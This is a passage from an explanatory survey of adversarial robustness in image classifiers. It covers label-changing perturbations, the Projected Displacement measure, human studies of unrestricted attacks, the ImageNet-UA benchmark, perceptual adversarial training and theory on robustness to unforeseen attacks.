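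Their most striking result concerns a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a set limit can alter the model's answer on a given share of test images. The proof guaranteed 87% accuracy on MNIST at a limit of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images at this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. A program that always repeated the original label would score about the same, because people gave a new label to 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The proof correctly guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but that answer is wrong when the digit has changed.

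Ordinary test images do not reveal this problem. MNIST's digits are centred and upright, so a model can do well by relying on features that happen to correlate with a digit in this dataset. For example, an 8 tends to have more bright pixels than other digits, and an L∞ change of 0.4 barely changes that count. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such shortcuts less useful and improved agreement with people, but networks trained this way to resist large L∞ changes still did worse than the undefended one.

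A limit of 0.3 or 0.4 is about ten times the standard limit on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone could train models to withstand such large changes. For colour photographs, they rely on examples. In one, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. In another, taken from earlier work, an L∞ change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain. These examples show that the conflict can arise in photographs, but not how often it affects a standard test.

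### Label changes at the standard CIFAR-10 limit

Bartoldson and colleagues measured this for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255. They had first tried to find out how far adversarial training could go, using scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Their simplest version is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants that the researchers fit to the results of many training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Most of the training images were synthetic, so the full formula also takes account of how closely they resemble real ones.

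The fitted value of α is 0.24, so making a network ten times larger reduces the first term by only about 42%. With unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality, the loss would level off at E = 0.48. The researchers convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained models:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

This gives the predicted ceiling of about 90%. The exact figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond the 73.71% that their best model reached. A second formula fits the data about equally well but has E = 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% on the same line. Using images from one of the best generators they tested, instead of perfect ones, lowers the ceiling to about 84%. They also estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

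To explain the ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set.

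For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The attack had given these images visible features of another animal or object. The other invalid images had become too unclear to recognise. Assuming people would also have been right on the 7,371 images the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

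This agreement may be partly a coincidence. All three people belonged to the research team, and they mislabeled roughly one in ten of the unaltered images, so some of their errors come from the tiny size of CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness in the same sense that the network's accuracy under attack measures its robustness.

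Invalid images explain only part of the network's failures. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%. This leaves a gap of 17 points on images whose label people can still recognise. The list of invalid images covers only attacks on this network, so another model's attacked images would need to be labelled separately.

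Label changes can therefore make a robustness score too low or too high. If an attack turns an image of a horse into a convincing dog and the model classifies it as a dog, the test counts an error even though people would agree with that label. If the model still classifies it as a horse, the test counts a success even though that label is now wrong. Adversarial training has the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that their training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training would still have taught the network to classify as a horse.

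### Measuring movement towards other classes

Another response is to replace the norm with a measure that accounts for the direction of a change as well as its size. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents such a measure, called Projected Displacement. It is based on unsafe directions, where a direction is unsafe for a given image if moving far enough along it changes the image's true label.

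Nobody can list every unsafe direction, so the researchers estimate them from training images. For ImageNet, they choose 50 representative images from each class. If x is the image under attack and z is a representative of another class, the direction from x to z is unsafe, because z has a different label. With 999 other classes, each image has 49,950 of these directions. The threat of a change δ is

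PD(x, δ) = the largest value, over all z, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖z − x‖₂)

Here u is the direction from x to z, scaled to length 1, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image in that direction. The formula divides this distance by half the distance from x to z and takes the largest result. A threat of 1 means that δ moves the image halfway towards some image of another class.

Suppose that each image consists of only two pixel values, and that the only representative of another class lies 10 units to the right of x, so half the distance is 5. A change of 4 units to the right has a threat of 4/5 = 0.8. A change of 4 units upwards has the same L2 norm but a threat of 0. Moving 3 units right and 4 up gives a threat of 3/5 = 0.6, which is lower than that of the first change even though the move is longer.

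The formula uses half the distance to an image of another class as a rough guess at where the label changes. If it used the full distance, a picture nine-tenths of the way to that image would have a threat of 0.9 and count as safe. If threat were measured using the true boundaries between classes, a perfect classifier would withstand every change with a threat below 1, so robustness would never conflict with correct answers. The practical version lacks this guarantee because it relies on a sample of images and the halfway guess.

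Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate Projected Displacement with four changes to a photograph of rose hips. All four have the same L∞ norm, 240/255, but their Projected Displacement values are 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for random noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for an unsafe change, which turns the picture into a different class. A cut-off at 1 would exclude the unsafe change, but it would also exclude the motion blur, which leaves the label unchanged.

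In a larger test, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and image compression, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They compared the average threat of these corruptions with that of replacing a photograph with one from a different class. Many of the corruptions had L∞ norms as large as those of the replacements. Projected Displacement and DreamSim, a neural network tuned to people's judgements of similarity, both gave most of them lower values than the replacements.

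This comparison favours the new measure because the measure's unsafe directions point from one photograph to another of a different class, and the unsafe changes in the test are also differences between such photographs. A harder test would use small edits that change the label, like the strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. The researchers also assumed that the corruptions were safe without asking people to label the results, even though the most severe fog and snow remove much of the picture.

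Projected Displacement has a practical advantage over learned distances such as DreamSim or LPIPS, which compare images by their features inside a neural network that attackers can also fool. The changes that Projected Displacement allows also form a set with flat sides, so an attack can return to that set after each step, much as PGD does with a norm bound. Users can also make the measure count only changes to the object, which lowered the threat from 1.4 to 0 for a change confined to the background of one photograph.

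Muthukumar and colleagues re-tested six models from the RobustBench leaderboard on ImageNet, allowing only changes that satisfied both an L∞ limit of 16/255 and a limit on Projected Displacement. The best model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. These gains may be due more to the attack than to the models, because the researchers ran AutoAttack with the L∞ limit alone and then adjusted the results to meet both limits. In the L1 tests by Shirian and colleagues, attacks adjusted afterwards in this way were sometimes far weaker than attacks kept within the extra limit throughout. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that adapted attacks often give lower scores.

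### Attacks with no norm limit

Unrestricted attacks drop the numerical limit and require only that the image keep its meaning. Some shift the hue and saturation of a whole picture but leave its brightness alone. Others recolour only areas, such as walls, that could plausibly have many colours. Still others use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The attacker steers this process towards a picture that the classifier gets wrong, while the generator keeps the picture realistic.

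Norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks can be described in the same terms. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025), an attack draws images from a probability distribution proportional to the product of two others, one favouring images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class and one favouring images close to the original. If closeness means a small L2 distance, the second distribution is a bell curve centred on the original image. An image generator can supply a distribution that instead favours images with similar content. The researchers train the generator on many images of the same subject, such as one particular corgi, so the attack can produce a new image of the dog in a different pose and place.

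It is harder to decide whether a label is correct when a generator produces a new picture. A norm-bounded attack only slightly changes a picture that a person has already labelled. The label of a generated picture depends on whether the generator has drawn the right thing, which nobody can check by measuring the distance to an original.

### Whether people notice the changes

Inventors of unrestricted attacks often say that people will not notice the changes. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this claim for three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks, with 346 participants who had passed checks of their colour vision, understanding and attention. Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 images altered by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The attacks had been run against an adversarially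 trained network, so small changes would rarely have caused a misclassification.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether altered images look as real as unaltered ones. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because when it finds no difference, the study may simply have had too few participants. They treated average ratings within 0.2 points of each other as practically the same, a margin based on how much the ratings of real photographs varied between random groups of 50 participants. An attack passed only if there was statistical evidence against a difference of more than 0.2 points in either direction.

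All six attacks failed. The table gives the average ratings, along with the share of images on which each attack fooled the network.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the network | Real images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
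| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

The smallest gap between real and altered images is 1.1 points, more than five times the equivalence test's margin. This suggests a real difference, which failing the test would not prove by itself. AdvPP had the smallest gap and fooled the network least often, while Natural Color Fool had the largest gap and fooled it most often. Six attacks are too few to establish a general trade-off.

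The changes were easier to spot than they would be in everyday life because participants knew that some images had been altered, had read about common kinds of editing, and saw 50 examples of the same attack. Attacking a less robust network might also have required smaller changes. Still, automatic measures of image quality could not replace human judgment. Natural Color Fool ranked as the most realistic attack on a score combining seven of these measures, but participants gave its images the lowest ratings.

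### Looking unedited and keeping the label

Fazlija and colleagues asked whether an image looked real or modified, not what it showed, so their results don't show how many of the altered images kept their label. In one of their examples, Natural Color Fool added unrealistic red colouring to a green lizard. People can easily see the edit, but the image still shows a lizard, so a classifier that calls it something else has made a mistake. ACA's images are less clear-cut. They resemble the originals only vaguely and often show the main object abstractly, so some may have lost their label as well as their realism.

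An image can also look natural but have the wrong label. If someone neatly redraws a 3 as a 5, a person who has never seen the original has no reason to suspect an edit. Sharif and colleagues tested whether people gave their altered digits a new label, but not whether the digits looked edited. They recognise the difference and note that a study of disguises at an airport would need to test whether guards notice anything odd.

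Scoring robustness requires a label for each altered image, because without one nobody can tell whether the classifier is wrong. Whether the edit is visible matters only if the attacker needs to avoid suspicion. Among the attackers Gilmer and colleagues describe, the banned visitor who has to get past guards needs to avoid suspicion, but the person illegally streaming a boxing match does not.

A study can determine whether an altered image should keep its label by asking people to name the object, as researchers also do with controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models disagree. Such a study need not be expensive, since Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack at about £215. Future participants could name what they see in each image before judging whether it is real.

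## Does robustness to one attack carry over to others?

Training a classifier against one attack usually makes it more robust to others, but far less than training against those attacks directly would. The benefit can be almost complete or close to zero, depending on the new attack.

ImageNet-UA, the suite of fog, snow and other attacks that Kang and colleagues built, is the most direct test of whether robustness to one attack carries over to others. Its two versions use different attacks, images and scoring formulas, so scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other.

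### The held-out attacks

In the earlier version, developers may train on L∞ and L2 attacks, and the test consists of six others. All six follow the model's gradient, as PGD does, but most of them adjust the settings of a visual effect instead of individual pixels:

- Elastic warps the picture. Each pixel takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, and the attacker chooses the direction and distance. The attack smooths these displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together and the object bends without breaking up.
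- Fog covers the picture with a cloudy pattern from an algorithm that normally produces random fog. The attacker chooses the algorithm's parameters.
- Snow places small flakes at random positions and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor adds a texture made of many small striped patches and adjusts properties such as the direction of the stripes.
- JPEG alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store a picture.
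- L1 changes pixels directly, within a limit in the L1 norm.

Optimised versions of effects such as snow are much more damaging than random ones. Kang and colleagues found that faint snowflakes chosen by the attack caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

### How the score works

Each attack has its own unit of size, so the same ε means different things for fog and for warping. The choice of size can also change the conclusion. One model that had trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist warping well when the distortion was small, but failed when it was larger. Kang and colleagues therefore test every attack at six sizes, which they choose as follows:

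1. They start from the largest size that does almost no harm to a model trained against the attack. On their 100-class version of ImageNet, this means an accuracy within 3 points of 87%.
2. They stop at the size where even such a model falls below 25% accuracy, or where the images start to confuse people.
3. Between these two sizes, they double ε repeatedly. At each step they record the best accuracy that any model trained against the attack achieves, which they call adversarial training accuracy (ATA).
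4. They keep the six sizes whose ATA values come closest to those of the L∞ attack, which fall from 84.6% at the smallest size to 12.9% at the largest.

The six sizes are only roughly matched across attacks. At the largest, ATA is 64.7% for fog but 1.1% for JPEG, so the fog test is much milder.

The score for one attack is called UAR, short for unforeseen attack robustness, which Kang and colleagues announced in August 2019. It compares the model's accuracy with what direct training could have achieved:

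UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the six ATA values)

In an invented example, a model's accuracy is 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% as the snow gets stronger, which adds up to 250. The ATA values are 85%, 80%, 75%, 65%, 55% and 40%, which add up to 400. The UAR is 100 × 250/400 = 62.5, so the model has 62.5% of the accuracy that training against snow could have given it. The mean unforeseen score, or mUAR, is the average UAR over the six held-out attacks.

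### Stronger L∞ training can make a model less robust

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks: the six above plus L∞ and L2. The table shows some of the results on the 100-class dataset, where ε is given for pixel values between 0 and 1. During training, the size of each attack was random, up to a maximum of ε.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score (UAR) | L2 score (UAR) | Mean unforeseen score (mUAR) |
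|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

L∞ training at 4/255 triples the mean unforeseen score, so some robustness carries over. Training beyond 8/255, however, makes the model more robust to L∞ attacks but less robust to the others. A tester who used only L∞ attacks would prefer the model trained at 16/255 to the one trained at 4/255, although the 4/255 model has better clean accuracy and a better mean unforeseen score.

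The decline starts above the limits that RobustBench uses. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about training with much larger L∞ limits, but it doesn't show that the limits used to train current leaderboard models are already too large.

L2 training produced the highest mean scores and substantially improved results against every held-out attack except fog. But a score of 50.7 is still far below those of models trained on the same attack they are tested against, which can exceed 80 and often exceed 90.

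Robustness can also improve without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised an ordinary network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images helped less, raising its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

### The later version and its average

In the later version of the paper, which includes models from 2023, Kang and colleagues expanded the suite to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new by their count. The main score uses eight. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor return in revised forms, and four others join them:

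- Wood overlays rings that look like wood grain.
- Glitch turns the picture grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel makes the picture blocky, as if it had a lower resolution.

The new score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is the model's average accuracy under the eight attacks at a medium size. It covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and does not divide by ATA. People still picked the right label for 91% of the images attacked at the chosen sizes, so most remain recognisable.

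The table adds each model's results against its least and most damaging attack. The L∞ column gives accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255.

| Model and training | Clean | L∞ | UA2 | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) | 6.3% (Wood) |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) | 23.9% (Wood) |
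| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) | 39.7% (JPEG) |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) | 47.9% (Wood) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) | 39.1% (Elastic) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) | 46.2% (Kaleidoscope) |

L∞ training also raises UA2. The robust ConvNeXt scores 22.3%, while an ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size scores 9.7%. But a model can score fairly well without L∞ robustness. PGD fools ConvNeXt-V2-large on every image, yet that model's UA2 is close to the robust ConvNeXt's.

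The average can hide an almost total failure. The robust ConvNeXt averages 22.3% across the eight attacks but scores only 2.5% under Kaleidoscope, its worst result. UA2 is a sensible summary if each attack is equally likely, as its definition assumes. If an attacker can choose among the eight, the model's accuracy is at most 2.5%, and it may be lower because different attacks can succeed on different images.

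A single attack can also decide which of two models looks more robust. Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training because the L2-trained ResNet-50 has the higher UA2, 13.9% against 10.0%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the JPEG attack, where the two models score 39.7% and 6.9%. Their averages over the other seven attacks are nearly equal, at 10.2% and 10.4%. The later results alone are therefore a weak reason to prefer L2 training, though this doesn't refute the L2 advantage reported in the paper's earlier version, which used different attacks and sizes.

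### Weak attacks make models look better

DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled images, has the highest UA2 in the table. It also kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, which is surprising for a model with no adversarial training. When Kang and colleagues used two of the stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0%, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

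Quadrupling the PGD limit barely reduced DINOv2's accuracy, which was 16.7% at 2/255, 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. Such a small drop is a standard sign that an attack's search is failing. All eight UA2 attacks use the same kind of search, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be too high as well. Kang and colleagues suggest using AutoAttack's methods in future tests.

Without optimisation, the test can rank models in the wrong order. When the effects had random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% and the L∞-trained one 40.6%. After optimisation, they scored 1.6% and 10.0%. Random effects measure how well a model copes with accidental damage, and adversarial training can make it cope worse. Trying many random settings also works much less well than following the gradient. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left UA2 at 74.1%, while a gradient-based search reduced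 it to 7.2%.

The attacker's access to the model matters for the same reason. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny averaged 12.2% when the attacker could use its gradients. When the attacker prepared the images on a ResNet-50 instead, ConvNeXt-V2-tiny averaged 67.7%, not far below the 74.7% it scored under random effects.

### Training on several attacks at once

If robustness carries over only partly, training on more attacks might help. In the earlier version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues attacked each training image in two ways and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. Combining L∞ and L2 attacks took twice as much computation as L2 training but raised the best mean unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

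Training on other combinations of attacks worked less well than training on one attack. At the largest L1 size in the comparison, a model trained only on L1 scored 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. Adding L∞ attacks to its training lowered these scores to 62 and 44, so the model became less robust even to L∞ attacks.

Elastic attacks, which warp the image, showed a clearer conflict. A model trained only on Elastic attacks scored 91 against them and 31 against L∞ attacks. Adding L∞ attacks at 16/255 to the training raised the L∞ score to 69 but lowered the Elastic score to 43. No jointly trained model matched the Elastic scores of models trained on Elastic attacks alone.

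These results may depend on the training method. In the later version of their paper, Kang and colleagues test Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to add to training images so that the model resists several norms at once. On CIFAR-10, they report a UA2 of 51.1% for this method, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training and 21.4% for L2 training. The L2 baseline looks unusually weak, since another L2-trained network of the same design scores 45.8% elsewhere in the paper. Meta Noise Generation still scores about five points higher than that network.

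Better training data can help as much as extra attacks. Networks trained on 50 million generated images reached a UA2 of 51.2% with L2 attacks and 51.5% with L∞ attacks. The PixMix method blends training images with patterned pictures such as fractals. Adding it to L∞ training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

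A developer can train on a broad set of image changes that includes many attacks, instead of adding attacks one by one. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines such a set using LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which measures the distance between two images by comparing the responses they produce inside a neural network.

To calculate it, a program runs both images through the network and records the responses of every layer. At each position in a layer, it scales the responses of the different feature detectors so that together they form a vector of length 1. If two detectors respond with 3 and 4, for example, the scaled values are 0.6 and 0.8. Responses of 6 and 8 would give the same scaled values, so a change that only strengthens both detectors equally adds nothing to the distance. The program then divides by the square root of the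 number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the values into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

An attacker who must stay within a distance ε cannot simply clip each pixel, as in L∞ PGD, because the permitted set has a complicated shape. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, uses a penalty and looks for the altered image x̃ that maximises

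margin(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so the classifier is wrong when the margin is positive. The penalty is zero while the image stays within the limit and grows steadily as the image moves past it. The attack also searches for a suitable penalty weight λ, because the image can move too far past the limit if λ is too low, and the attack has more trouble causing an error if λ is too high.

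Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training but uses images from a faster version of this attack. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks, none of which the perceptually trained model was trained on. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five attacks, which is a harder test than average accuracy across them. The perceptually trained model was right on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for an L2-trained model and 0.5% for an L∞-trained one.

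The method protects less well against its own Lagrangian attack, which reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues also asked online participants how noticeable seven kinds of attack were, and LPIPS distances agreed well with their answers. This supports using LPIPS to measure how noticeable those attacks are, but not attacks designed to fool the network that LPIPS uses.

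### How unforeseen the test attacks are

The five test attacks were only partly new to the perceptually trained model. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS attack is stronger than the test attacks and already contains a large portion of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' own results support this, since their attack fooled a model on the images where the L2 and warping attacks succeeded, and on others.

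ImageNet-UA offers a more independent check. In the later version, perceptual training reaches a UA2 of 26.2% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 25.0% for the best L2-trained model and 17.5% for the best L∞-trained one. Its lead over L2 training is about one point, compared with 20 points in the original test. Part of the difference may be because UA2 averages accuracy across attacks instead of requiring the model to withstand all of them, but perceptual training also seems to help less against attacks that are less similar to those used in training.

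Some researchers use "unseen" even more loosely. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests purification defences, which use an image generator to clean up a picture before classification. It tunes the defences on L∞ attacks and counts L1 and L2 attacks as unseen threats. All three are norm-bounded changes to pixels, so good results provide little evidence of robustness to warping or fog.

ImageNet-UA has a similar problem. Its Fog, Snow, Pixel and JPEG attacks were inspired by an older public set of image corruptions, so a developer who tunes a model on those corruptions has prepared for a milder form of the test without breaking the rule against training on its attacks. The PixMix augmentation and the Wood attack both overlay patterns on an image, so a gain from PixMix may partly reflect this resemblance. The problem grows with time, as more developers compare their methods on the same eight attacks and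 tend to keep whatever happens to work on them.

### When robustness should carry over

Dai and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which a threat model T is unforeseen if it allows every change that the training threat model S allows and some others. They then derive a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on T than on S.

They treat a classifier as two parts: a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h measures how far an attacker can move the features:

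V(h, T) = average over images x of the largest ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ for any x₁ and x₂ that T allows for x

Their main result is

worst-case loss on T ≤ worst-case loss on S + ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how much g can magnify a change in the features, and ρ limits how much the loss function can magnify a change in the class scores. The proof uses the fact that both threat models allow the original image, so the loss on the original is no higher than the worst-case loss on S. Moving from the original to any image in T changes the features by no more than the largest distance in the definition of V, and the rest of the model can magnify that change by at most ρ · σ. If ρ · σ is 2 and the variation is 0.3, the worst-case loss can rise by at most 0.6 from S to T.

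The developer cannot calculate V(h, T), because T is unknown. The result becomes useful only if low variation on S ensures low variation on T. Dai and colleagues express this with an expansion function s, for which

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

must hold for every feature extractor the developer might use, and s must shrink to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, reducing the variation on S also lowers the limit for T.

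An expansion function exists for some combinations of model and threat but not others. With no adversarial training, S contains only the original image, so the variation on S is always zero while the variation on T can be large. No expansion function can then exist, and the theory gives no guarantee. For linear feature extractors that meet a technical condition, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between any two norm bounds. This makes sense because doubling the change in a linear function's input doubles the change in its output, so its behaviour on small changes determines its behaviour on large ones. Neural networks lack this property, since their output can be almost constant within the training limit and change sharply just outside it.

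In measurements of 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks on L∞ and L2 threats, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation on the larger threat in every comparison. This is encouraging for norm bounds, but it doesn't prove that an expansion function exists for neural networks in general, beyond those measured.

The theory suggests adding a penalty for high variation on S to ordinary adversarial training. The table shows the effect on a small CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ attacks at 8/255. In the rows below the second, the attacker may use either the training attack or the attack named in that row.

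| Attacks allowed | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| Training attack only | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| L∞ at 12/255 | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| L2 at 1 | 24.94% | 24.38% |
| Warping | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| Recolouring | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| All of these | 2.48% | 12.59% |

Without the penalty, L∞ robustness carries over completely to recolouring but hardly at all to warping. The penalty improves robustness most against warping, slightly reduces L2 robustness, and lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points.

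The penalty combines better with perceptual training. With a large LPIPS limit, it raised accuracy under the Lagrangian attack from 9.8% to 30.8% and slightly improved clean accuracy. Against a combination of L∞, L2, warping and recolouring, accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. On ImageNet-UA, adding the penalty to perceptual training raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

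Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can be very loose and may predict actual losses poorly. It is mainly useful for showing that robustness carries over only if features that stay stable under the training attack also stay fairly stable under the new one.

### Small departures from the training attack

Robustness can fail to carry over even when only the perturbation limit ε changes. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several L∞ limits and tested each one at all of them. The network trained at 1/255 correctly classified 86.80% of images attacked at 1/255 but only 20.50% at 8/255. Training at 8/255 instead raised accuracy at 8/255 to 43.10% but lowered it at 1/255 to 80.27%.

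Hou and Liu's solution is a single network that takes ε as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. The same architecture then reached 87.46% at 1/255 and 45.16% at 8/255. A defender usually doesn't know how strong an attack will be, and so can't reliably set ε to match it, although Hou and Liu report that the network also handles attacks that don't match the input. The scores come from a 20-step PGD attack, so a stronger attack might lower them.

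In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) took the pattern that the one-step FGSM attack adds to an image and slightly transformed it before applying it. Models that had withstood ordinary FGSM became vulnerable, including models considered robust to AutoAttack.

The explanation depends on whether the transformed pattern stays within the original limit. If it does, AutoAttack should have found similar failures, so its scores for these models were too high, possibly because of gradient masking. If it doesn't, the models' robustness did not extend to the new changes. Amerehi and Healy warn both that defences can generalise poorly and that narrow tests can inflate their scores.

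### Do larger models and more data help?

Robustness to many kinds of change might also come from general improvements in vision models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 36 models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes:

- random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness
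- two families of geometric masks, similar to those in some CAPTCHA tests
- unrelated objects added to the picture
- common corruptions such as noise and blur
- drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of the object

None of the attacks used the model's gradients. The researchers measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the change. For the artistic images, which have no unaltered originals, they estimated this share from accuracy on similar ordinary photographs.

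They fitted separate formulas for the number of training images and the number of adjustable weights in the model:

attack success (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images)

attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(weights)

Training on ten times more data is therefore associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points, and using a model ten times larger with a drop of about 13.4 points. Across the full range of training set sizes, the first formula predicts a fall from about 36% to 23%.

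Much of the apparent benefit of more training data disappears after accounting for model size. Larger models usually train on more images, and the correlation between the two in this study is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a gain of only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size was still associated with a gain of 12.53. The exact split between the two is uncertain because the study covers 36 models that also differ in design and data quality.

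Data quality may matter more than quantity. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images did nearly as well. Several CLIP models, trained on images and captions collected from the web, did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on images with geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not masks with new colours. As with adversarial training, robustness extended to some variations of the training attack but not to others that look just as minor to a person.

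Six participants classified masked images into ten categories, with 25 images at each of four difficulty levels. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level. On the hardest masks, even the best of the five models tested misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised. Six participants are enough to show that people can still recognise the masked images, but too few to estimate human accuracy precisely.

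The scaling results describe robustness to fixed or random changes, and they may not hold against an attacker who optimises each image. For example, the two largest versions of DINOv2 were among the most robust models in this study, but the accuracy of one of them, DINOv2 ViT-large, fell to 0.0% when Kang and colleagues used AutoAttack's methods.

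## Attacks restricted to chosen spatial frequencies

Evaluators can also look for gaps in a defence by restricting the attacker to chosen spatial frequencies, which range from broad, smooth shading to pixel-sized speckle. The results are easy to misread because some of these attacks stay within the usual norm bound and others exceed it.

### Images as sums of gratings

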